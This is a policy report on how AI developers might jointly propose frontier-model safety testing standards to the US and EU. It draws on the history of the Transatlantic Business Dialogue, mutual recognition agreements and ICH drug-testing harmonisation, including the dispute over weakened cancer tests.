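# Industry-led common agendas for AI safety standards across jurisdictions

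## What is a common standards agenda, and what does government endorsement mean?

An industry-led common agenda is a list of technical standards that companies in one field agree should exist and ask the governments of several jurisdictions to endorse. The list usually ranks the standards by priority and often includes draft text. In artificial intelligence, the hardest case is frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Several companies that build these models might, for example, agree on how to test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network without human guidance. They would write down the method and ask Washington and Brussels to accept the results, so that one round of testing could serve both markets.

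"Accept" could mean many things here, from a minister calling the method a welcome step to a regulator treating every model that passes as lawful. The regulator's acceptance is far more valuable to the companies, but it also does far more damage if the method turns out to be poor.

### Agenda, standard, assessment, law

Debates about AI standards tend to run together four things that differ in who writes them and in how much force they have.

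A standards agenda is a plan of work, and both governments and companies draw them up. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, published one for AI in 2024. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) uses it to illustrate what frontier AI safety needs. NIST listed some topics as urgent and ready for standards, including shared practices for testing and evaluating models, and plans for responding to incidents. It held back others because the science was too immature, such as techniques for explaining how a model reaches its output. An agenda has no legal force, but the way it sorts topics can influence international standards. Fort points out that the two largest international bodies in the field, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, for electrical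 technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), don't set their own agendas. They take up what their members propose, so whoever arrives with a finished list and a draft has a head start.

A standard is a written specification. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a text counts as a standard only if a recognised standards body has adopted it for repeated or continuous use and compliance is voluntary. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which instructs US federal agencies on private standards, defines the term more loosely. It includes test methods, terminology and management practices, whoever wrote them, but excludes codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. A company's published principles are therefore not a standard in either jurisdiction. A written procedure for testing a model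 could be a standard in the United States as soon as it is published, but in the EU only after a recognised body adopts it.

Conformity assessment means showing that someone has met the requirements. Under the American circular, a supplier's own declaration and an outside laboratory's tests and certificate both count, with no preference between them. Two AI developers could therefore follow the same standard while one assesses itself and the other hires an outside laboratory. An agenda that doesn't specify who does the assessment leaves out much of what a government would want to know.

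Law determines what companies must do and how much risk the public has to bear. A standard can specify how a laboratory should measure the help a model gives with a pathogen, but a legislature or regulator decides how much help is too much. Under Office of Management and Budget policy, an agency that uses a private standard still determines the acceptable level of risk itself.

Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* uses toys to illustrate how laws and technical standards work together. The law may require that a toy be safe without listing every test, and a technical standard supplies the tests. A manufacturer that follows the standard has a ready-made way to prove that it has met the law. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that it achieves the same result.

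### The American and European systems

The United States leaves most standards to private bodies. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 require federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" from these bodies instead of standards the government writes for itself, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical.

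The Office of Management and Budget asks that a consensus body be open to interested parties, balanced so that no single interest dominates, and bound by due process with a way to hear appeals. It must also reach general agreement, though not unanimity. A group of AI developers drafting alone would struggle to meet the balance condition, but an agency may use other private standards where no suitable consensus standard exists. Credible work in progress can also hold off a government standard, which gives companies a reason to start early. If a consensus body will probably publish something suitable in time, the agency should join or follow that work instead of writing its own standard. However, the agency itself decides whether a standard is "impractical", which covers any standard that would fail to serve its needs, and the circular gives companies no new grounds to sue if they disagree.

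In the EU, the process starts from the 2012 regulation, which recognises three European standards organisations. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a yearly programme of the standards it plans to request. This programme is also a common agenda, but it is written by a public body. The Commission then sends a request that sets a deadline and content requirements, and the organisation has a month to say whether it accepts.

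Experts from industry, public authorities, consumer groups and universities draft the text. Since a 2022 amendment, however, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the resulting text. The Commission and the organisation check the text against the request, and if it satisfies the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that anyone who follows it meets the rule it covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. CEN and CENELEC were already leading such work for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, when Fort wrote in 2024.

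An industry agenda fits the American process better than the European one, because in the United States private organisations can write a text before the government decides whether it is useful, whereas in the EU the political decision comes first. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants standards to keep following political decisions and the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking them against EU law.

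The Commission has become somewhat more open to outside texts. In October 2026 it proposed revising the regulation, partly to cut the average time it takes to produce a European standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the proposal would allow wider use of external technical specifications under defined conditions and would let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. The need for standards on testing frontier models is plausibly both. But the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to adopt the proposal, and an AI company would need to check the conditions closely before relying on it.

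### Degrees of endorsement

A government can lend authority to a privately written text in at least six ways, listed here roughly from least to most demanding for the government.

Officials can attend meetings about an agenda or praise it without committing the government to anything. The company still gets to present its views and learns of official objections early. More than 1,400 people from federal agencies sit on the technical committees of ASTM International, an American body that writes voluntary standards. Under the Office of Management and Budget's circular, their presence does not amount to agreement with a committee's decisions. For AI, the natural US participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had no regulatory powers, as Araujo, Fort and Guest noted in *Understanding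 the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). A company can infer little from such a unit's praise about how an enforcement agency will behave.

When a government co-signs an agenda with companies, it stakes some of its own reputation on the text. It also makes a promise, but usually one that no court will enforce and that a later government can neglect without repealing anything. For example, in 2019 governments and technology companies together adopted the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by each side on terrorist and violent extremist content online.

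Procurement gives companies a financial reason to follow a standard. An agency can write a standard into its contracts, and ASTM International reports that agencies often choose its standards for this. Companies that already comply gain a customer and an advantage over rivals that do not. The requirement covers only the government's own purchases, and the government can change it at the next tender. A developer that does not want to sell to the government can ignore the requirement, which is a serious gap if the danger comes from a model the government never buys.

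Most companies chiefly want standards to be cited as a means of compliance, the European route just described. Gândul reports that there are about 27,000 European standards, of which some 3,650 are harmonised. A company that follows a harmonised standard knows in advance what will satisfy the authorities, who must then show that it has fallen short. The government keeps its law and can withdraw the citation, but until it does, it cannot treat compliance with the standard as insufficient without making a case. For AI, this is the level of endorsement at which a weak test does real harm, because a dangerous model that passes is legally protected until somebody objects successfully.

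A government can also supervise the private body and leave the individual texts largely to it. In American securities trading, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes and enforces rules for brokers, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Companies keep much of the drafting with people who know the trade. The government permanently needs staff who understand the subject well enough to overrule the body, and it will share the blame when the body fails.

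Finally, a government can make the text binding. American agencies do this when they incorporate a standard by reference in a regulation. In the EU, a direct reference in law can make a voluntary standard mandatory, according to EESC (2026), the highlights of a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. A binding standard protects a careful developer from being undercut by a careless one, because both must comply. But every developer loses the right to prove safety by another method.

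A government that turns a private standard into law has to deal with limited public access to the text and with the standard going out of date. Standards bodies often sell their texts, but the European Court of Justice wants standards to be public and free, according to the EESC highlights. The American circular recommends reviewing incorporated standards every three to five years, and ISO and IEC typically revise theirs every five years, according to Fort. Both intervals suit products that change slowly, such as ladders, better than they suit frontier models.

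### When does a standard count as international?

Trade law also gives leverage to companies that want two governments to accept one text. The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* favours international standards as a way to make production more efficient and trade easier. When every country has a different technical rule, a manufacturer must redesign or retest its product for each, and a government can disguise protection for its own firms as technical detail. WTO members must therefore use a relevant international standard as a basis for their mandatory technical rules if one exists or is nearly complete, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective.

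Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, describe a persistent tension between this duty and governments' freedom to choose a standard and decide how to use it. A government that follows an international standard also benefits from a rebuttable presumption that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

The agreement covers products. The Office of Management and Budget notes that it excludes services and government procurement, which fall under other WTO agreements. An AI model that customers use over the internet looks much more like a service than a product. If trade lawyers class it as a service, this duty does not apply, and the companies could only make the weaker argument that governments should act as though it did.

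Nor does the agreement name the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for bodies that develop international standards:

- Transparency: the body gives early public notice of new work, supplies drafts on request, and allows time for written comments that it then takes into account.
- Openness: relevant bodies from at least all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from the proposal of new work to the vote.
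- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards answer real regulatory and market needs, do not distort competition or stifle innovation, and where possible specify results and not designs.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of others.
- The development dimension: the body looks for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

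*How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) calls this arguably the most important decision the committee had taken in more than twenty years, and examines 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had incorporated it. Some American free trade agreements use the principles to determine whether an international standard exists. A forum of a few AI developers, most of them American, would fail the openness principle. To pass, it would have to admit bodies from every WTO member, including China, and give them a say in both the agenda and the wording.

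Even if a forum passed this test, its two main audiences, the United States and the European Union, disagree about what makes a standard international. Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM International, reads the decision of 2000 to mean that a standard is international because of the process behind it, whatever the body is called. That reading suits ASTM, a private American organisation with customers abroad, but it also fits the circular, under which a voluntary consensus standard can qualify if its makers followed the principles. The EU's regulation recognises three international bodies by name, which are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The United States could therefore treat an industry text as an international standard while the EU treated it as a private document, unless one of those three bodies adopted it first. The joint ISO and IEC committee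 on AI is the most likely to do so, but when Fort surveyed the field in 2024, standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology and general AI standards and had produced little on frontier safety.

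## What did transatlantic business dialogues achieve on trade standards?

Companies have already tried giving the United States and the EU a single list of requests. The Transatlantic Business Dialogue, which began in 1995, brought together chief executives who wanted to test a product once and sell it in both markets, much as an AI developer might today. Both governments backed it from the start and acted on some of its recommendations. It had much less success with several kinds of product that can injure people, which is the part of its record most relevant to AI safety.

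### How the dialogue worked

Officials started the dialogue, which the European Commission and the US Commerce Department jointly sponsored. CORDIS's *EU and US prepare Transatlantic Business Dialogue* (1995) describes a steering committee of chief executives, business associations and officials from both sides. More than half of the leading companies that replied to an initial questionnaire about the obstacles they faced wanted governments to deal with administrative hurdles first. European Sources Online quotes a Commission official who was surprised that testing and certification seemed to cause companies more problems than high tariffs. A manufacturer can add a tariff to its price, but it may not be able to sell a product at all without the required certificate.

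The first conference took place in Seville on 10 and 11 November 1995. The European Union's *EU and US Firms to Meet in Seville* (1995) announced that more than 120 companies would draw up recommendations for the EU-US summit in December. The two sides had never before formally invited business to contribute to a summit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *American, European Leaders Begin Trade Conference in Spain* (1995), the European commissioner Leon Brittan warned the companies that officials were not offering "a blank check in advance". European Voice reported that officials nevertheless agreed to tell business leaders by 31 January which proposals they could carry out, and to report progress to the next summit by June.

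Two chief executives chaired the dialogue, one from each side of the Atlantic. It had no official secretariat in its early years. Fifteen issue groups worked on subjects such as certification, investment and intellectual property, and an annual conference brought chief executives together with senior officials. The 1996 conference in Chicago drew about 200 people from industry and 100 from government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

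Brittan said after Chicago that if business leaders from both sides could agree on a joint list of what to do next, governments would struggle to explain why they couldn't do it. An official can usually dismiss a foreign company's complaint about local rules as a bid for advantage, but that is harder when local companies have signed the same complaint.

The slogan for this work, "approved once, accepted everywhere", could mean two things. On a modest reading, a laboratory in Germany tests a product against American rules and the American authorities accept its certificate. The manufacturer avoids a second laboratory but still has to satisfy two sets of rules. On a more ambitious reading, the United States admits a product because it meets European rules, even where American rules differ. The manufacturer can then build one version for both markets, which is worth far more, but the American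 regulator has to trust a European judgement about how safe a product must be.

The mutual recognition agreements that governments reached covered only certification, although the original idea had been to recognise standards as well, according to *Review of the Framework for Relations*, a 2005 independent study for the European Commission by Peterson, Doherty and colleagues. For a frontier model, recognising certification would let a European laboratory run the tests that American rules required. If standards were recognised too, the United States would treat a model as safe because the EU did.

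### How much did governments adopt?

In May 1998 the companies gave both governments a scorecard that listed priorities with deadlines, some of them "immediate". They expected governments to carry out half of the recommendations by December. In a covering letter, the co-chairs, Lodewijk de Vink of the drug company Warner-Lambert and Jürgen Schrempp of Daimler-Benz, praised "significant, concrete action" on more than a third of the recommendations, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *TABD* (1998) reports.

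Business groups often present their influence this way, but the figure isn't an adoption rate. "Action" can mean anything from a signed agreement to the opening of talks. The companies scored the results themselves, and a simple count gives a customs form the same weight as a treaty. The figure also doesn't show how much governments would have done without the dialogue. Both parties that published it had reason to favor a high number. The co-chairs needed to convince other chief executives that the dialogue was worth their time, and the Observatory wanted to show that business had too much power.

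Early progress may have been quick because many of the requests were easy to grant. According to a Commerce Department survey that the Observatory cites, the US administration could carry out roughly half of the proposals without Congress, while the rest needed more than its approval. The survey covered only proposals that the companies had picked, so it doesn't support the Observatory's conclusion that half of all trade policy could bypass Congress.

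Peterson and colleagues interviewed close to 200 people in Washington, Brussels and European capitals, and heard that the dialogue had dealt with the easiest requests, the "low-hanging fruit", by the end of the Clinton administration. The list of requests had meanwhile grown long, with companies presenting more than 140 recommendations at the 1999 Berlin conference, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Social events and scripted speeches took up much of the annual conference, working groups stopped producing specific proposals, and senior officials became harder to reach. In 2003 and 2004 the members nearly disbanded the dialogue.

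Peterson and colleagues describe a problem that an AI agenda could also face. Whenever the dialogue succeeded, more companies brought issues to it, and the agenda turned into what the study calls a "laundry list". Chief executives have little patience for such lists, and without the executives' involvement the dialogue was just another lobby. The TransAtlantic Business Dialogue's own paper, *Stakeholder Consultation on the Transatlantic Economic Partnership*, describes the chief executives as personally responsible for setting the dialogue's objectives and driving its work.

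The members saved the dialogue by scaling it back. They dropped the annual conference, replaced the working groups with one policy committee on each side of the Atlantic, and concentrated on a few issues with clear benefits for business. The Brussels committee included both American and European companies, but the Washington committee had only American members. This made it hard for the two sides to agree on a common position before they lobbied the US government.

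### The six annexes of 1998

The most concrete attempt at "approved once, accepted everywhere" was the Mutual Recognition Agreement, which negotiators concluded in June 1997 and which took effect in December 1998. The agreement has one framework text and six annexes, each for a different sector (European Community and United States, 1998). The table lists what each annex covered and its status in 2005, as Peterson and colleagues described it.

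| Annex | What each side would accept from the other | Position in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Test results and certificates | No delay mentioned |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another) | Test results and certificates | No delay mentioned |
| Recreational craft | Test results and certificates | No delay mentioned |
| Electrical safety | Test results and certificates | Significant delays |
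| Medical devices | Reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations | Significant delays |
| Drug manufacturing | Reports of factory inspections | Significant delays |

An annex that is not listed as delayed has not necessarily succeeded. When the Commission reviewed progress in October 2000, it found the agreement's implementation disappointing overall. Golberg likewise writes in *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check* that the agreement did not produce the expected results.

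The annexes on medical devices and drugs placed the greatest demands on regulators. Drug factories have to follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on matters such as hygiene, record-keeping and quality checks. Without an agreement, a European factory that exports to the United States may have to satisfy both its own national inspectors and those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the drug annex, as the FDA (1998) set out in its rule, the agency could instead rely on a report from European inspectors it hadn't trained. American patients would bear the consequences if those inspectors made a mistake.

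The negotiators knew this would take time. The medical devices annex began with a three-year transition for regulators to build confidence in one another's work. That period ended in December 2001. More than three years later, Peterson and colleagues still listed medical devices among the delayed annexes. Drug inspections were also running late, more than six years after the agreement took effect.

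### Danger or organisation?

Danger alone can't explain which agreements stalled, although the pattern in the table suggests that it was the obstacle. Faulty wiring, a defective pacemaker or a contaminated medicine can kill, whereas a telephone that interferes with a radio is mostly a nuisance. But boats can sink, and Peterson and colleagues don't list recreational craft among the delays. Golberg also counts aviation and marine equipment among the areas where EU-US sectoral agreements have had positive results, and safety matters at least as much on an aircraft or a ship as in a plug. Ships and aircraft already operate under international safety conventions, which plausibly made it easier for each side to trust the other's approvals.

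Peterson and colleagues blame the delays mainly on American regulators, who were slow to accept certification by European regulators and private laboratories as equivalent to their own. A 2002 study they cite found that regulators, especially American ones, resisted "compromising" their mandates to make trade easier. The American regulators' legal duty was to the American public and did not include saving exporters money. Checking a foreign inspectorate also took staff and money away from an agency's main work, so some of the officials involved wanted each side to set aside separate funds for international cooperation. Confidentiality also limited what information regulators could share.

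The study calls for some caution because the European Commission paid for it and European officials wrote all the archive documents it drew on, although the researchers also interviewed many Americans. The word "slow" also reflects a trade negotiator's point of view. An agency that spends years checking whether foreign inspectors are good enough may be doing what its legislature wants.

Still, two other transatlantic dialogues from the same period support the view that organisation mattered. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States demanded passenger data from European airlines and began screening shipping containers in foreign ports, which caused serious disputes with the EU over highly sensitive matters of public safety. In 2004 the two sides created a dialogue on border and transport security between the officials who ran the policies. Participants told Peterson and colleagues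 that it got "the right people in the room", and officials on both sides found that it strengthened their position at home. This is early evidence, because the dialogue had met only twice when the study appeared. But a separate dialogue between financial regulators, which began in 2002, had by then eased several conflicts over American accounting and auditing rules, even though the American agencies had a reputation for ignoring foreign views.

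In both cases the regulators had a problem of their own to solve, whereas under the Mutual Recognition Agreement they were mostly solving one for exporters.

Better organisation was not enough to settle the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified crops. EU and American regulators worked on testing protocols and tried letting companies apply for approval in both markets at once, with similar data. Independent experts wrote a joint report, and the business, consumer and environmental dialogues all called for a settlement. But EU regulators treated genetically modified products as inherently different from others, while American regulators treated them as substantially equivalent. European law also left more room for considerations other than science. The United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003.

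Two governments can therefore agree on how to run a test and still disagree about what the result means, as could easily happen with frontier models.

The history of the annexes also raises the question of whose acceptance AI companies need. Medical device makers had to persuade the FDA. For a shared AI test, the obvious partner is CAISI, the US testing unit. It might agree to a common method faster than the FDA would have, because its agreement would bind nobody.

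### Did business have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory called the dialogue "in effect a policy-making body" and objected to its secrecy and to who benefited from it. The obstacles to trade that companies wanted governments to remove included environmental, health and worker protections, and governments could act on many of the recommendations without a vote in Congress or the European Parliament. The companies also asked for an "industry-led, market-driven, self-regulatory approach" to electronic commerce and data protection.

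Some senior officials were sympathetic. At the Berlin conference in 1999, the European commissioner Erkki Liikanen said it was hard to regulate the future in an age of rapid technological change. He thought it was much easier for industries to find their own solutions through self-regulation or standards.

The usual reply is that governments also launched dialogues for labour in 1996, consumers in 1998 and environmental groups in 1999. Peterson and colleagues write that the consumer dialogue was created mainly as a counterweight to the business one. It grew to about 65 organisations, and its members found it useful for meeting and working with one another.

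This reply is weak in practice. The labour dialogue collapsed after a few meetings, and the environmental dialogue disbanded in 2000, the year after its launch. The consumer dialogue survived but never had access comparable to that of business. The two business chairs usually met the presidents at each summit for about 15 minutes and then held longer talks with other senior officials. Consumer groups asked for equal time but didn't get it. A representative told the researchers that before the 2004 summit in Ireland, officials consulted business early and made the consumer groups only a "second-hand offer" of a meeting below presidential level. The groups stayed away in protest.

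Some of this difference was due to money, as most consumer organisations in the dialogue were small, had a local or state focus, and struggled to fund their running costs. Their closest contacts in Washington were with agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the FDA, whereas the business dialogue could reach the White House. Some American officials also regarded the consumer dialogue as an advocacy group that didn't represent "real civil society", and they seem not to have held the companies to the same standard.

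Critics were right that the process was unequal, but they overestimated what it could deliver. The dialogue had privileged access, including the attention of presidents, but could not get an electrical safety annex to work on time. Nor could it control independent agencies or legislatures. Peterson and colleagues' interviewers found that most members of Congress knew little about the EU or its formal relations with the United States.

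### The successors, from 1998 to 2016

The two governments responded to slow progress mostly by creating new forums. In 1998 they launched the Transatlantic Economic Partnership, with a steering group, expert groups and later an "early warning" system for draft rules that might disrupt trade. The system worked reasonably well at alerting officials, who were rarely surprised, but no legislator had to change a rule because of a warning. By 2005 the steering group had not met since the previous summer, and its biotechnology group had not met since 2000. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the economic agenda had made "almost no measurable progress" in five years.

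They were more positive about transatlantic relations as a whole than about economic regulation. Of 170 items they traced through the Commission's archives, on subjects from counter-terrorism to trade, the two sides had fully achieved 76, partly achieved 61 and failed to achieve 33.

The Transatlantic Economic Council followed in 2007. BusinessEurope (2007), which represents European employers' federations, asked for "binding mechanisms" to make regulators cooperate systematically. It also wanted a chart of who was responsible for what, because there were already at least 15 separate sector dialogues. Governments offered a looser arrangement, a high-level forum on regulatory cooperation that met twice in a year to discuss subjects including product safety, new technologies and risk assessment (White House, 2008). Officials also looked at how each side weighs effects on trade when it assesses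 a new rule. Golberg writes that this work led to changes in the EU's guidelines and in a US executive order, but that the parties did not follow it up.

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, judged that all these efforts had "produced only modest results". It does not sympathize with the critics of business influence, so its agreement with them on this point carries some weight.

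The most ambitious attempt was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed trade agreement with a large section on regulation. Its negotiators concentrated on how each side makes rules. Their aims, which Perez and Dudley quote in *Experiences in International Regulatory Cooperation*, included early consultation on important regulations, impact assessments and periodic reviews of existing rules. These commitments would have given companies more chances to influence a rule before it became law, but companies would still have had to meet each side's rules.

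Chase and Pelkmans (2015), in *This time it's different*, expected the outcome of the talks to be "significant, but not ambitious". They thought that political and legal limits on both sides would restrict cooperation, and that this should reassure people who feared a loss of protection. The talks failed, so their prediction was never tested. A trade agreement has the advantage of binding later governments, but it also ties regulatory cooperation to every other dispute in the negotiation. A disagreement over beef could delay an AI test standard for years.

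### The Trade and Technology Council

After TTIP, the Commission looked for something with less at stake. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Commission proposed a Trade and Technology Council as a simple way to keep talking, but the first Trump administration ignored the invitation. The Biden administration accepted it. The EU and the US set up the council in June 2021 to cooperate on new technologies, including AI and semiconductors (PISM, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, 2025).

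Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* (2024) credits the council with coordinating sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with work on economic security aimed at China. It calls the results on trade and green technology "less remarkable". The council did best when governments faced an urgent common threat, which fits the earlier experience with border security. This might give AI companies some encouragement if the US and the EU came to see dangerous models as such a threat.

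On AI, officials produced a joint roadmap and a shared list of terms. Laboratories need common definitions to compare results, but definitions don't specify how to test a model, and neither document required regulators to accept the other side's results. By 2024 the council had made less progress towards mutual acceptance of results for AI than negotiators had made for telephones in 1998.

Business groups wanted more practical results. The Transatlantic Business Initiative (2023) complained that the third ministerial meeting "fell short of expectations" and made 14 recommendations for the fourth. It asked for outcomes that mattered commercially and could survive a change of leadership on either side. In a separate paper, *Moving Forward to a New Digital Transatlantic Agenda*, it asked the two sides to work together on roadmaps for international standards, which is close to asking for a common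 agenda. AmCham EU's *The future of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) called for clearer objectives, simpler workstreams and more involvement of outside groups. Chief executives and officials had made much the same complaints about the business dialogue twenty years earlier.

Business had hoped the council would become permanent, but it never did. Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) described the sixth meeting, held in Leuven in April 2024, as the last "for the time being". Eunews (2024) reported that, with elections approaching on both sides, the Commission would say only that the partners would reflect on "lessons learned" and possible ways forward. *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council* (Belton and Gruenig, 2025) describes the council's launch as a signal that the Biden administration intended to reaffirm the relationship. Because the council was so closely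 associated with one president, it was always likely to suffer under a successor who disagreed with him.

In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, PISM expected the council to matter less, given his scepticism about international institutions and his rhetoric towards the EU. Trade talks continued, but tariffs became the main subject. The two sides issued a joint statement in August 2025, and the Council of the EU adopted two regulations in June 2026 to implement the EU's tariff reductions.

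EU-US trade in goods and services grew from about €856 billion in 2015 to €1.77 trillion in 2025, according to the Council, without TTIP and with most regulatory differences still in place. Peterson and colleagues observed in 2005 that regulatory barriers do not affect the overwhelming majority of transatlantic business. Governments therefore feel little economic pressure to accept each other's tests. If PISM is right about the council, AI companies with a joint list would also have to persuade Washington and Brussels separately.

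## How has industry-written safety regulation worked in other fields?

The transatlantic dialogues mostly concerned rules that governments had already written. In several other fields, companies have helped write the safety rules. The table compares five of these cases, which differ most in what happens to a company that ignores the rules.

| Field | Who wrote the rules | Who could enforce them | Where they spread | Effect on safety |
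|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Regulators and companies together | National regulators | From the EU, Japan and the US to many other markets | Unclear overall; critics argue that cancer testing became weaker |
| Medical devices | Regulators and companies, then from 2011 a forum of regulators | National regulators | From five founding members to a wider group | Unclear |
| Nuclear power | Companies that run American reactors | The companies' own institute, with a public regulator behind it | The US, with a looser worldwide version | Fewer incidents, though public rules tightened too |
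| Chemicals | Trade associations | The associations, which at first imposed few penalties | More than 60 countries | More pollution than at comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
| DNA synthesis | Companies that make DNA to order | Each company for itself | Several countries, by voluntary membership | Unclear |

### Drugs: rules that regulators apply

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must give regulators evidence from laboratory, animal and human tests. Until 1990 each country set its own requirements, and companies often had to repeat the work for each market. In April 1990, the regulators and research-based drug companies of the United States, the EU and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), it had by then produced 67 guidelines on how to manufacture drugs, test them on animals and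 run clinical trials. It had also created a common application format, so a company can organise its evidence once for several regulators. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) reports that ICH had 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026.

A proposal becomes a guideline in five steps, after the members have chosen a topic and set up a working group:

1. Experts from regulators and companies draft a technical document, and the group's topic leaders sign it off.
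2. All members, including the industry associations, must agree on the document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
3. Regulators consult the public in their own regions, and the working group goes through the comments.
4. The regulators alone adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect.

Industry's formal say ends halfway through the second step, but companies still influence the text after that. EFPIA, the association of European drug companies, has the right to appoint experts to all working groups, which also handle the public's comments. When regulators later vote on their own, they vote on a text that company scientists helped write.

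Companies used to have more power in ICH. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018) reports that regulators and industry associations held equal numbers of votes until ICH reformed itself in 2015. ICH's own history dates the change to 2012, when its steering committee agreed to give regulators the final say. Both dates may be right if the committee agreed on the principle in 2012 and wrote it into formal rules in 2015, when ICH became a legal association. Either way, companies were equal partners for more than twenty years, and ICH wrote most of its guidelines in that time.

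The international drug industry federation also housed ICH's secretariat and at first paid for it. Members now pay fees instead. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016) lists less dependence on this kind of industry funding among the reform's aims. Lindström-Gommers was a European Commission official who chaired the ICH Assembly, where all members make decisions.

ICH's guidelines have force because the regulators who adopt them also decide whether a drug may be sold. ICH itself cannot fine a company or ban a drug. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines is responsible for turning each finished text into a European guideline, according to the EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. Before joining ICH, a regulator must have put three of its guidelines into effect, covering drug stability, the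 manufacture of active ingredients, and the conduct of clinical trials. The Transatlantic Business Dialogue had no promise from regulators that they would put its recommendations into effect.

Even so, regulators don't always apply ICH standards in the same way. Wiktorowicz and colleagues found that the FDA used its own standard for the regular safety reports that companies must file after a drug goes on sale. A company that preferred the ICH version had to apply for a waiver.

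### Did harmonisation weaken cancer tests?

The most serious criticism of ICH is about tests for cancer. Clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes tumours decades later, so companies also give the drug to animals for most of the animals' lives. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, Abraham and Reed (2003) concluded from documents and interviews that ICH had sacrificed safety standards in these tests for faster drug development. Their paper *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* applies the same criticism to toxicology in general and argues that regulators and companies used talk of innovation to justify looser testing.

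Some tests became shorter. Before ICH, Canada required long-term toxicity tests in animals to last 18 months and Japan required 12, and both came down to six months, according to Wiktorowicz and colleagues, who draw partly on Abraham and Reed. A shorter test takes less time and money, but it can miss a harm that takes a year to appear.

Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, give the most detailed account of the cancer tests, drawing on 53 interviews in Europe and the United States. By the late 1970s, they write, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan already shared a standard of one long test in rats and another in mice, so there was little left to harmonise. At ICH, the drug industry and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse test because they thought its results were irrelevant to people. The FDA refused, since substances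 that cause tumours in more than one species are the most likely to threaten humans.

In 1997 the parties agreed on a compromise that let companies replace the long mouse test with a six-month test on mice genetically altered to develop cancer faster. Nobody had yet shown that the new test could reliably detect carcinogens, as some of ICH's own experts acknowledged. In its *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals*, Public Citizen objected to giving up the mouse test on these terms and pointed out that three of ICH's six members were industry associations.

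Industry ran the check afterwards, through a programme that cost $35 million and involved 55 laboratories. About thirty companies provided the core funding, and all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The organisers did not consult the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, which has long experience in classifying carcinogens. One of the programme's industry leaders told Abraham and Ballinger that the agency was "political".

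The choice of test substances mattered even more. Companies worried that the altered mice would raise false alarms about harmless drugs, but a regulator responsible for public health should worry more about carcinogens that the test misses. Of the 21 substances the programme selected, 15 did not cause cancer in humans and only six did. A former senior FDA scientist said that regulators would have made a different selection, but the agency went along with it.

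Laboratories ran 32 tests of the six human carcinogens on the altered mice. The results were correct in 17 tests (53 per cent), wrongly negative in nine and unclear in six. The tests correctly identified all the substances that were harmless to both humans and rodents. American and European regulators accepted the programme's favourable reading of these results, but a British expert committee on carcinogens concluded that none of the altered mice were a suitable replacement for the long test.

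Companies avoided the version of the test that often came out positive and mostly used another that rarely did. By the mid-2000s the FDA had received results from this second version for 17 drugs, and 16 were negative. Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive in rats and in laboratory tests for genetic damage. Alarmed, regulators recommended testing 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15.

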